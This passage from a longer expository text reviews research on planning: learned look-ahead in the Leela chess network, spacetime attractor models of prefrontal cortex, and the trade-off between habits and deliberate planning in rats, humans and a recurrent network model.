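The network has two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and the value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In the full program, both guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by going down from the current position again and again. At each position s it follows the move a with the highest score on this rule, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a paper they revised in 2026, set out:

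Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried move a in position s, and the sum runs over all legal moves b. P(s,a) is the policy's probability for the move, Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions reached through it, and c sets the weight on exploring. When the search reaches a new position, the value head evaluates it, and the search includes the result in the average for every move on the path.

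Suppose the policy gives a quiet move a 90% probability and a sacrifice 10%, and c = 2. After 100 visits, the search has tried the quiet move 95 times, with an average value of 0.1, and the sacrifice 5 times, with an average of 0.8 because it wins by force. The quiet move scores 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 × 10/96, or about 0.29. The sacrifice scores 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 × 10/6, or about 1.13. If the averages hold, the sacrifice gets all of the next 900 visits, for a total of 905 out of 1,000.

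Leela's developers train the policy head to match these shares. Here the target for the sacrifice would be 90.5%, though the network had given it 10%. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains why this helps: search concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest values, so its shares make a better policy than the network's own, provided the value estimates are accurate enough. The improved network can then guide a better search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the search as an expert and the network as its apprentice. (The version of Leela in most of this research learned from searches that an earlier network had guided.)

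The target contains the search's evaluation of each move but not the continuations behind it. The network could learn to match the target by recognising the kinds of position in which sacrifices tend to work, or by working out what follows the sacrifice. We can't determine which it does from good play alone.

Even a network that looks ahead might do so in a limited way. A person considering a knight sacrifice looks ahead by following one line of play, in which a pawn takes the knight and a rook then gives checkmate. Comparing this line with one that starts with a quiet move is a small search. The person must then play the move that came out better. A network could follow a line without comparing it with others, or compare lines and still play the worse move.

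### Following one line

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues published the first evidence that Leela's network looks ahead. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. (A move here is one player's turn, so the same player makes the first and third moves.) They kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not, and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

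Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares and updates them through 15 layers. Attention heads carry information between squares, each using a 64 × 64 table of weights that sets how much each square receives from every other. The probability of a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about future moves would also be stored on the squares those moves involve.

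To test this, they made a slightly altered copy of each board, for example with a pawn removed. They picked alterations that ruined the best move according to Leela but barely changed the smaller network's choice. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations of one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board, an intervention called activation patching. They measured its effect by the fall in the correct move's log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability Leela assigned to that move.

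In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The altered square and the landing square of the first move also matter, for obvious reasons. Among the remaining 61 squares, patching the most important one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%.

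One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's, which in the example would be from h4 to g6. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting all 4,095 of the head's other weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

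A sceptic could say that h4 matters only because it is a good square for attacking the king on the board as it stands. Another experiment makes this less likely. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads that connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. They took puzzles that continue beyond the third move and blocked what the matching heads carried out of that move's landing square. If a rook was due to land there, they blocked the rook heads. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network was evidently using information about what the piece could do from a square it had not yet reached. (Its designers gave it some help, because the input marks which squares any piece could reach from each square in one move.)

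Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move. Given the activations h₁ at the first move's landing square, it scores every square y by

(U hᵧ) · (V h₁)

where hᵧ holds the activations at y, and U and V are learned tables of weights. The highest score was on the correct square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights. A probe trained on the raw board, the check that Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban, would have been a more direct comparison. It might have done better than 15%.

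These experiments show that the network can look ahead along one line and that doing so affects its choice of move. They don't show how often it does this in ordinary play. The puzzles were hard ones that Leela had solved. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. That was true of only 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker when the squares differed.

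### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, using the same network. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves share a landing square, because the network handled these patterns differently. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most patterns, though in some the effect was barely visible. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe could find that square only slightly better than in a random network. Cruz concluded that seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent, are near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

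The head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth when the squares form a similar pattern. This suggests that the network has a general mechanism it can use at several depths, as look-ahead would require, rather than a collection of memorised tricks. But other patterns relied on different heads, and for some patterns no single head stood out.

The evidence that the network works out the opponent's replies is weaker than the evidence that it works out the player's own later moves. Probes could read the replies from the network, but patching the squares of those replies had little effect unless one of the player's own moves used the same square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the player's move look any worse.

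In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) measured how well a newer Leela network solves checkmate puzzles of different depths without search. A puzzle counted as solved if the network's top move kept the forced checkmate at every step.

| Player's moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Cruz counts each player's turn as a move, so a checkmate in five takes nine moves. The newer network may look further ahead than the one he studied, or it may find the start of many long checkmates without following them to the end.

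To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted how both lines would continue with fairly high confidence. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all his conditions. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Information about both lines was therefore present in the same forward pass, and both affected the choice of move.

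This is less than it may seem, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. The network gives each move a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula as the chaining model of Enquist and colleagues, with β = 1. If two moves are level at 50% and patching lowers one score by 1, the other move rises to 73%, even though nothing about its own line has changed. The result could therefore occur even if no part of the network compares the two lines before the output.

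The newer network seems to score its candidate moves mostly separately, then choose between them at the output. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into features, small units that each respond to something fairly specific, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. The 100 most influential features for each of the two most likely moves in a position overlapped by only 7.05% on average, and by 1.63% when the network was confident. In confident positions, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67.1%, but those for the rival move by only 1.8%.

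A simple search program compares lines by scoring how each one turns out and choosing the highest score. The network would be doing the same if its scores also reflected how lines turned out. But Cruz's experiment shows only that a later move affects the score, not that the score measures the line's result. The features that Lin and colleagues traced belong to first moves, and many describe the present board. So there is reasonable evidence that two lines can compete, but not that the network compares their outcomes, let alone searches a tree of them. Cruz says he can't definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

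### Right moves that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues asked what the network would play if it stopped early. They sent each layer's activations to the policy head, skipping the remaining layers but keeping their rescaling. This produced a full set of move probabilities for every layer. The network often ranked the right move first in a middle layer but ranked a different move first at the end. They called these positions forgotten puzzles.

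The dataset, selected with rules much like those of Jenner and colleagues, contained 23,601 solved positions and 8,648 forgotten ones. A position counted as forgotten only if the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the correct earlier moves had been played, so the network could probably find the continuation. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead.

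The value head preferred the position after the right move to the position after the network's own choice in 97.0% of cases. That sounds as if the network knew better, but the value head had to evaluate the two resulting positions in separate passes. The researchers had in effect run a search one move deep for it. The result shows that such a comparison would have corrected the choice, but not that the network had made one. (One-step search with a value network does generally choose better moves than a policy alone, as *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) notes.)

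Repeating the earlier experiments on the forgotten positions is a better test of what happened during the original pass. Patching gave the same pattern as on solved positions, with somewhat smaller effects. The probe found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. So the network still had information about the winning line, and this information raised the probability of the right first move, though not by enough.

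Middle layers might also have found some of these moves by luck, since they favour attacking moves, which are often correct in puzzles. Luck is hard to rule out for each puzzle, but in 63.4% of cases the right move still ranked first after the last attention step and fell only in the final calculation on each square. Sandmann and colleagues then selected forgotten puzzles in which the right move ranked first in the second-to-last layer and patching showed signs of look-ahead. When they cut the single weight that carries information back from the third move, the right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, so in those, at least, look-ahead had put it there. In the others, different heads may have done the same work, or simpler cues may have been enough.

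Sandmann and colleagues investigated what lowers the right move's ranking, using measures from an older version of the chess program Stockfish, such as king safety. For each layer, they calculated how much the moves it favoured would change each measure on average. Early and middle layers tended to favour attack, and late layers increasingly favoured safety. The researchers then shifted the activations in layer 13, just before the final layer, in a direction they had worked out from ordinary games, so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

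On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push led the network to solve 519 it had missed and fail 129 it had solved. The network now solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in this set, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so the push did more than release solutions the network had already found. Pushing the network toward riskier moves helps on puzzles in general because the answer is often a sacrifice. The higher rate on forgotten puzzles fits the idea that a bias toward safe moves had overridden a solution, but 71.7% overestimates how often look-ahead alone had found one.

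Lin and colleagues traced a similar mistake in the newer network. White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they switched off a feature that registers a white pawn near White's king, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence. This is only one position, but checkmate in one needs almost no look-ahead, so the failure must lie in how the network weighs what it has computed.

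When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits and ranked it first in 99.4% of cases, so the training method didn't cause the forgetting. Such positions are probably rare in training, so the network learned a preference that works well in most games and applied it to these puzzles, where it doesn't. With enough search, the full program still finds the right move.

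In this network, look-ahead influences the move but doesn't always decide it. Luo and colleagues found a similar dissociation in language models, though the evidence that the network uses the information is stronger for the chess network. The late layers discard some winning sacrifices, but they also greatly improve play overall. In a tournament between layers, the moves favoured by the second-to-last layer earned a rating of 1,670, while those of the full network earned 2,268.

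Further training can recover some of the lost moves. When the newer network chose wrongly in a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. After Miłosz and colleagues trained it further through self-play without search, it chose the right move in 29% of those cases and played at least as well as before. Training on puzzle solutions alone raised its puzzle score much more, from 93.9% to 96.8%, but lowered its playing strength by about 258 rating points.

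## Whole plans in the prefrontal cortex and in trained networks

The Sokoban and chess networks both carry information about later moves while they choose the first one. In 1951 the neurophysiologist Karl Lashley argued that brains must do this too, because a chain of reflexes can't produce ordered behaviour. He was opposing the view, shared by Hull, that the sensation from each movement triggers the next. *The problem of serial order in behavior* (Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues, 2007), a review named after Lashley's paper, sets out his three main arguments. Movements can continue when sensory feedback is interrupted. Some sequences run too fast for the feedback from one movement to start the next. And people make errors that reveal what they were about to do. For instance, when speakers swap two words by mistake, they usually swap a noun with a noun, and the later noun could hardly come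 out early unless they had already prepared it.

The first two arguments apply only to chains that run through the senses. A chain inside the brain, in which each pattern of activity triggers the next, needs no sensory feedback, and *Neural Competitive Queuing of Ordinal Structure Underlies Skilled Sequential Action* describes modern models of this kind. Lashley proposed instead that the brain excites the units of a sequence before it executes them. *A Dynamical Model of Hierarchical Selection and Coordination in Speech Planning* describes this in modern terms as planning the units in parallel. The sequence could still be a memorised script. A pianist about to play a scale may have every note ready without having compared the scale with anything else.

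Recordings from monkeys have since supported the idea of parallel preparation. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) describes three such experiments. In one, monkeys used a joystick to steer a cursor through a maze in three moves. Before the first move, separate groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, were active for separate steps. One neuron might fire for "right" at the first step and another for "left" at the third. In another experiment, monkeys saw three of six targets light up and, after a delay, had to look at them in the same order. During the delay, the neural activity had three nearly independent parts, each representing the target at one position in the sequence.

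In the third experiment, monkeys sometimes had to look at the targets in reverse order. A decoder trained on the first target shown in the forward task also worked for the second of two targets in the backward task, which the monkey would look at first. So the activity seems to follow the order of the coming movements, not the order the targets appeared in.

Only the maze task required planning, since the experimenters supplied the sequence in the other two. Even in the maze, a well-trained monkey might have recalled a stored route. The recordings are good evidence that the prefrontal cortex can hold a whole sequence at once, but they don't show how it arrives at one.

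### Neurons for a place and a time

In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) propose a circuit that could do this. They started from attractor networks, whose activity settles into one of a limited set of stable patterns. Flies appear to track their heading with such a network. Neurons for similar directions excite one another and neurons for different directions inhibit one another, so the activity settles on a single heading.

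In the "spacetime attractor" of Jensen and colleagues, each neuron stands for a place and a delay, such as "at the cinema, four steps from now". Neurons for consecutive delays excite each other if the agent can get from one place to the other in a single step. Neurons for different places at the same delay inhibit each other, because the agent can't be in two places at once. The group with delay 0 receives the agent's present location as input, and every later group receives the reward available at each place at that time. When the network has settled, the activity r of the neuron for place i at delay δ satisfies

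r(δ, i) ∝ exp[βR(δ, i)] × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ r(δ−1, j) × Σₖ Aₖᵢ r(δ+1, k)

R is the reward and β sets its weight. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the agent can step from j to i and 0 otherwise, so the table A is a world model stored in the connections. The first sum measures how well the place fits the previous step of the plan, and the second measures how well it fits the next. The activity within each group always adds up to 1, which is how rivals inhibit one another.

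Suppose an agent stands in the top left corner, A1, of an open 3 × 3 grid with rows A to C and columns 1 to 3, and has to make two moves. It can get a small reward at B1, just below it, after the first move, or a larger one at A3, the top right corner, after the second, but not both. The small reward multiplies activity by 2 and the large one by 20. At the start, the group for the second move is equally active at all nine squares, so it supports both possible first moves equally, and the small reward puts B1 ahead by two to one. The table shows a simplified calculation that updates the first-move group and then the second-move group in each round.

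| | A2 after one move | B1 after one move | A3 after two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Round 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Round 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Settled | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

In round 2, the three squares next to A2 hold 0.93 of the second group's activity, mostly at A3. The three next to B1 hold only 0.29, which the small reward doubles to 0.57. A2 therefore gets 0.93/(0.93 + 0.57), or 0.62. A reward two moves away has reversed the choice of first move, and the agent steps right. The activity for A3 then shifts from the two-move group to the one-move group, so the agent can continue without replanning from the start.

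In simulations with two equally good routes to a goal, activity for both grew at first, and then the network settled on one, though not always the same one. When one route was shorter, the network reliably settled on it unless the experimenters started the network close to the longer route. It then stayed on the longer route, which shows that the circuit can get stuck on a suboptimal plan.

### Planning as inference

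The equation comes from an approach called planning as inference, which turns the choice of a plan into a question about probability. Imagine that the agent wanders at random, and then suppose that its journey turned out to be rewarding. Where had it probably gone? The answer weights each path by

P(path | success) ∝ P(path) × exp(β × total reward)

In the 3 × 3 example there are six possible two-move paths, all equally likely beforehand. The path through A2 to A3 has a weight of 20, the other two through A2 have a weight of 1 each, and the three through B1 have a weight of 2 each. A2 therefore has a probability of 22/28, or 0.79, and the network settled at 0.80. The small difference arises because the network keeps a separate set of probabilities for each step and does not record which second move goes with which first move.

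Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation can be poor, so they used an optimisation procedure to find the connections that brought the settled activity closest to the exact probabilities. The resulting design was much the same, with neighbouring groups linked according to the layout of the maze, plus some weak links between groups further apart in time.

Donnarumma and colleagues built a related model with one level for the plan and another for the movements, and used it to simulate all three monkey experiments. In the maze, the candidates for all three moves competed at the same time, and the first move was usually settled soonest. The model's match with the recordings was more telling in the backward task. A monkey that doesn't know how many targets are coming can't tell whether the first one it sees will be the first, second or third it has to look at, and in both the model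 and the recordings, activity for that target built up slowly.

They acknowledge that they chose some features of their simulated neurons to fit the data, so the match on those features is no evidence for the theory. Other models also keep all the items of a sequence active at once. In competitive queuing, the most active item goes first and then suppresses itself so that the next can follow. This can produce a remembered sequence, but it doesn't explain how the brain finds a route it hasn't been shown.

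### Four tasks

Jensen and colleagues compared the spacetime attractor with two agents, one using temporal-difference learning and the other using the successor representation (a stored table of expected future visits). The agents moved through 4 × 4 mazes for up to six steps, and the main measure was how often their first move was the best one.

| Task | Temporal-difference | Successor | Spacetime attractor |
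|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stays put on every trial | solves | solves | solves |
| Goal changes between trials | fails | solves | solves |
| Goal moves during the trial | fails | fails | solves |
| Random reward at every place and time | fails | fails | solves |

The temporal-difference agent learned one value for each place over 4,000 trials, so those values were out of date whenever the goal changed. The successor agent could combine its table with new rewards, but the table doesn't record when each visit will happen. The agent therefore values a square that the goal crosses at step two just as highly at step five. In the last task, which Jensen and colleagues call the reward landscape, every square has a new random reward at every step, and following the best path often means giving up an early reward for a later one.

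The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, because both agents had states that represented only places. As Jensen and colleagues concede in a supplementary discussion, a successor agent whose states combined place and time could also solve the reward landscape, though it would need a lot of computation. A temporal-difference agent with such states could handle rewards that change during a trial, as long as they changed in the same way every trial. The advantage in the table therefore comes mostly from representing time explicitly, and less from the way the network settles.

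A reviewer of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* objected that the reward inputs might already contain most of the plan. The worked example suggests otherwise, since the inputs favoured B1 for the first move but the network chose A2. However, the theory doesn't explain how a brain would find out what each place will be worth at each future moment and send that information to the right neurons, which is a large part of the work in many real plans.

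### What ordinary networks learned

The spacetime attractor's designers wired it to plan. To see whether training would produce the same solution, Jensen and colleagues trained five ordinary 800-unit recurrent networks on the reward landscape, each in a different maze. Each network received input showing all the coming rewards during a short planning period, then had to move without that input. Training also penalised large weights and high activity.

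These networks learned by copying the moves of an optimal agent, much as Leela's network learned from the results of search. Jensen and colleagues expect training on reward alone to produce something similar but have not tested this, so the Sokoban network is better evidence that planning can arise from reward.

Linear probes could decode the agent's location at each future step from a network's activity. The researchers tested each probe only on starting squares it had not trained on, so it couldn't succeed by learning what usually follows from a given square. A probe trained at the first step to decode the agent's location two steps later also worked at other steps, as the conveyor belt would require.

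The network's wiring provides more specific evidence. Jensen and colleagues worked out how strongly the activity pattern for each place and time drove each of the others. The connections between consecutive steps had a correlation of 0.91 with the layout of the network's own maze, compared with 0.72 for other mazes. The second figure is high presumably because all the mazes are 4 × 4 grids with many passages in common. The researchers left out the connections between the present and the first move, where training on correct moves could have produced the match directly.

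The researchers also intervened on the network's activity. In a maze with a good path and a slightly worse one, a weak push toward one square on the worse path had little effect. A strong push switched the whole represented path, including steps they had not pushed, so the network was keeping the steps consistent with one another. They measured the change in the represented path but not in the network's later moves.

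When the push ended, the trained network returned to the better path, while the hand-built version stayed on the worse one. So the trained network seems to have only one stable plan for a given set of inputs. The network does settle on a coherent path, but reviewers of the paper's first version doubted that "attractor" was the right word, partly because the networks ran for so few steps. The revised paper makes clear that the stable patterns depend on continuing input.

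For another set of networks, the arrangement of walls changed on every trial. These networks learned to represent future moves between squares instead of future squares, and the input for a wall suppressed the moves that would pass through it. With fixed weights, they planned nearly as well as networks trained in a single maze. This is strong evidence that they were using a model of what each move leads to, because when the route changes, a successor agent fails until it has learned the new one.

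What the networks learned depended heavily on the training task. Networks trained on fixed or moving goals did not reliably learn to represent the whole future, and they failed on the reward landscape, while networks trained on the landscape could also handle the simpler tasks. The simpler solutions used smaller weights and less activity, so the training penalties favoured them wherever they worked well enough. Some networks with these solutions seemed to represent whether the agent would visit a square but not when. Networks that saw the rewards throughout, and so didn't have to remember them, learned a solution similar to the full one but looked only four or five steps ahead. Networks with fewer than about 300 units never learned the task well. The full solution seems to have come from training on rewards that depend on both place and time, in too many combinations for any shortcut to cover.

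### Settling and searching

A search program such as the one in Leela extends one line of play at a time and can output the result of each line. The spacetime attractor evaluates many paths at once and settles on one, without scoring any whole path separately. This makes it fast in familiar places, but its connections must already encode the layout. Jensen and colleagues suggest that brains use both methods, with slower search for unfamiliar surroundings.

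The Sokoban network is more similar to the spacetime attractor, since its path channels also hold many possible steps at once and rival steps suppress one another. The main difference is that the path channels only separate near-term moves from later ones, while the spacetime attractor needs a full copy of the map for every step. That takes a lot of resources, and most of the simulations covered only six steps. A Sokoban plan can run to dozens of moves, but its targets stay in place, so the network rarely needs to represent exactly when a box will reach a square. This fits what Jensen and colleagues found with fixed goals.

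The locked box poses a different difficulty because the spacetime attractor assumes that the agent's actions don't change the layout, but fetching a key lets the agent pass through a door. Jensen and colleagues suggest that a neuron for "at the key" could release the neurons for going through the door later, though they haven't built such a network. Neurons could also stand for whole situations, such as "holding the key in front of the box", instead of places. The same equation would then apply, but the network would need many more neurons.

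### What would refute the theory

No existing data test the theory directly, as Jensen and colleagues say. The obvious experiment is to record from the prefrontal cortex while an animal plans in a familiar maze where rewards change from moment to moment. The theory would be wrong about how the animal plans if the neurons represented only one step at a time, or if they represented all the steps but the connections between the steps were unrelated to the layout of the maze.

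Simpler tasks are a weaker test of the theory because, under it, other parts of the brain may handle them. *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex* reports recordings from three animals that had to remember a goal during a delay, and the usual goal-related activity was missing. Animals can therefore remember a goal without the expected prefrontal code, but a single remembered goal may not need a spacetime attractor. Making this allowance for simpler tasks is reasonable given what the trained networks did, but it also shields the theory from much of the evidence that would count against it.

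Stimulation would provide stronger evidence. If an experimenter activates the neurons that represent being at a particular place in three moves, the animal should tend to arrive there on the third move, and its earlier steps should change to lead there. It would count against the theory if the animal headed there immediately or if its other planned steps stayed the same.

Lesions can test only where planning happens. Damage to the prefrontal cortex impairs people when different goals matter at different times, while mice without a cortex can still solve some spatial memory tasks. Both findings fit the spacetime attractor, but also any other theory that puts flexible planning in the prefrontal cortex. If animals still planned well for new, changing rewards after losing that region, the circuit would have to be somewhere else.

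## When stopping to plan is worth the time

The spacetime attractor plans before every move. A real animal can also act immediately on what it has already learned, which is useful because it can't collect food while it thinks. Thinking gives the animal no new information about the world, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to a better action whose benefit outweighs what the animal loses by waiting.

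Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, wrote this as a rule. An agent should work out the true value of an action a only if

VPI(a) > R̄τ

VPI is the value of perfect information, the reward the agent can expect to gain by learning the exact value of action a. R̄ is the reward the agent has recently earned per second, and τ is the number of seconds the thinking takes.

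Suppose the robot at the locked box can pull one of two strings. Its stored values are 5 for the left string and 4 for the right, but the true value of the right string is equally likely to be 2 or 6. If the robot found out that it was 6, it would switch to the right string and gain 1. If it found out that it was 2, it would still pull the left string and gain nothing. The value of perfect information is therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If thinking takes two seconds and the robot usually earns 0.1 per second, it loses 0.2 by waiting and should think. If it usually earns 0.4 per second, it loses 0.8 and should pull the left string immediately. After more practice, the robot may know that the right string is worth between 3.5 and 4.5. Thinking then has no value, because no answer in that range would change its choice.

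Rats behave roughly like this. At a junction in a maze they often pause and turn their heads one way and then the other before choosing, and they do it less after long training.

The rule can fail when the world changes, because the agent uses only its stored values to decide whether to plan. If the food behind the left string has spoiled, a well-practised robot still confidently values that string at 5. It estimates that planning would gain it nothing, so it pulls the string. Habits therefore survive outcome devaluation in the model, even though Keramati and colleagues assume that planning would give a perfect answer.

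### Which system to trust

An earlier proposal is based on accuracy and leaves out time. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain has a planner and a separate store of learned values. Each estimates what an action is worth and provides a variance, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. The animal uses the estimate with the smaller variance.

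The planner's estimates are more certain at first because it makes better use of experience. Once a rat learns that the tray holds food, the planner can immediately revalue the lever that fills the tray, while learning updates stored values one step at a time, working backward from the food. Long training removes this advantage. Daw and colleagues also assume that every step of search adds some error, even after long training, while looking up a stored value adds hardly any. Search would add error in this way if, for example, an animal could follow only some of the branches.

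Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, so the stored value eventually becomes the more reliable guide. Going to the tray is only one step away, and there the planner stays ahead. It also stays ahead when the rat has two actions that earn two different foods, because the rat then has less experience of each. Daw and colleagues compared the model with published experiments on rats:

| Training | Action | More certain system | Rats respond to devaluation? |
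|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | lever | planner | yes |
| Long, one action and one food | lever | stored values | no |
| Long, two actions and two foods | lever or chain | planner | yes |
| Long, one action and one food | going to the tray | planner | yes, on weaker evidence |

The model fits all four rows, but the switch to habit in the second row depends on the assumed search error. Without that error, the planner would remain the more certain system for the lever too.

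Brain damage gives better evidence that there are two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine, still respond to devaluation after long training. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. Each system can evidently take over when the other is missing. It is harder to learn from lesions how a healthy brain chooses between them.

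### Long practice in rats

In his classic 1982 study of practice, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for food and then made the food repellent. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less afterwards, but those that had earned 500 went on pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good.

Later experiments suggest that the amount of practice isn't the only thing that matters. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), extensively trained rats stayed sensitive to devaluation when a reward became available every 90 seconds on average, but not when one became available every 15 seconds. The rats in the 15-second group had also received more of the food, which might explain the difference. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) found that rats working for alcohol still pressed less after drinking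 their fill, even after at least 100 training sessions. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi et al., 2017) found that rats were insensitive to devaluation after two days of training, sensitive after eight and insensitive again after sixteen. Neither model predicts the insensitivity after two days, because in both, an inexperienced animal plans.

### Why it is hard to give people a habit

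In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people, too, kept pressing a key for a snack they no longer wanted if they had trained for three days instead of one. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to produce such an effect.

In one experiment, people pressed a pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist. They practised for either 6 or 99 trials, and then the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Two other experiments closely copied Tricomi's. People pressed keys for two snacks, ate one of them until they wanted no more, and went back to the keys. In New York, the one-day group had pressed 1,897 times on average and the three-day group 8,642 times. In Amsterdam, the averages were 2,105 and 11,407. In both cities, both groups pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, and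 longer training made no detectable difference. The data were about four times as likely if longer training had no effect on this as if it had one.

People did keep pressing somewhat for the devalued snack. Two more teams that failed to reproduce Tricomi's result concluded, roughly, that a habit can form within a day, because most people in both of their training groups had hardly adjusted their pressing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest instead that some people still wanted the snack. They might have meant to eat it later, or stopped eating before they were full. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced snacks with money, and devalued one outcome by making the player lose money for it. Among 107 people, training again made no difference, but this time most people stopped pressing for the bad outcome. Those who continued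 had often misunderstood the instructions. In the two earlier teams' data, too, people kept pressing more when eating had done less to put them off the snack, which is a good reason to doubt that their pressing was habit.

Changing what the action does, instead of what the reward is worth, hasn't helped detect habits in people either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, responding in any given second earned a reward 60% of the time and waiting earned nothing. The experimenters then rewarded waiting 90% of the time, so not responding earned more. People had practised one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in 6. They cut the more practised response from 90% of the available seconds to 38%, and the less practised one from 88% to 36%.

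The best evidence for an effect of practice comes from outside the laboratory. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023), 133 people played a phone game in which they could dig for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. They received a message, on the third day for some and the tenth for others, that their warehouse was full and more gold would be worthless that day. In the fitted model, visits to the game fell by 88% after short training but by only 77% and 72% in the two groups with long training. However, an index of how far each person had adapted showed no difference between short and long training, with averages of 0.47 and 0.45. The effect may be real, but the study needs to be replicated.

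People may also form habits in these experiments but override them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave a practised response when they had to answer very quickly, but answered correctly when they had longer to prepare. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports producing inflexible responses within a session of about an hour, though the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30% in another. If people do override their habits, laboratory tests that let them take their time mostly measure planning. A few days may also be too short for habits to form, since one diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite found that everyday habits took 66 days on average.

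### A network that learns when to imagine

None of these experiments can show how an agent might learn to make the trade between thinking and acting. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained networks to do it and compared them with people. (Jensen also led the later work on the spacetime attractor.)

Jensen and colleagues had 94 people play 40 mazes each and paid them by how often they reached a hidden goal. Each maze was a 4 × 4 grid, and a player who left on one side came back in on the opposite side. Once the player found the goal, the game moved them to a random square, from which they could return to the goal for another reward, until 20 seconds were up. To estimate how long people thought, the researchers allowed for the time each person took just to see the board and press a key. They measured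 this delay using other mazes with the best path marked. People thought longer when the goal was further away, and longest before the first move from each new starting square.

The model was a network of 100 recurrent units, which Jensen and colleagues trained five times from scratch. On each turn it could move, which took 400 milliseconds of the 20 seconds, or run a rollout, which took 120. In a rollout, the network picked an imaginary move from its own policy, predicted where that would lead, and repeated this until it reached the goal or had made eight moves. It then received the list of imagined moves as input, along with a signal for whether they had reached the goal. A rollout takes as long as 0.3 of a move, so it saves time only if it shortens the route by more than 0.3 moves on average.

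The designers gave the network the ability to imagine, set how much time a rollout took and its maximum length, and explicitly trained the network to predict its next position and the location of the goal. The result is therefore not evidence that imagination can arise from reward alone. The network still had to learn when to run a rollout, how many to run, and what to do with the result. The Sokoban network, by contrast, had no built-in "think" action and learned to pause by making idle moves.

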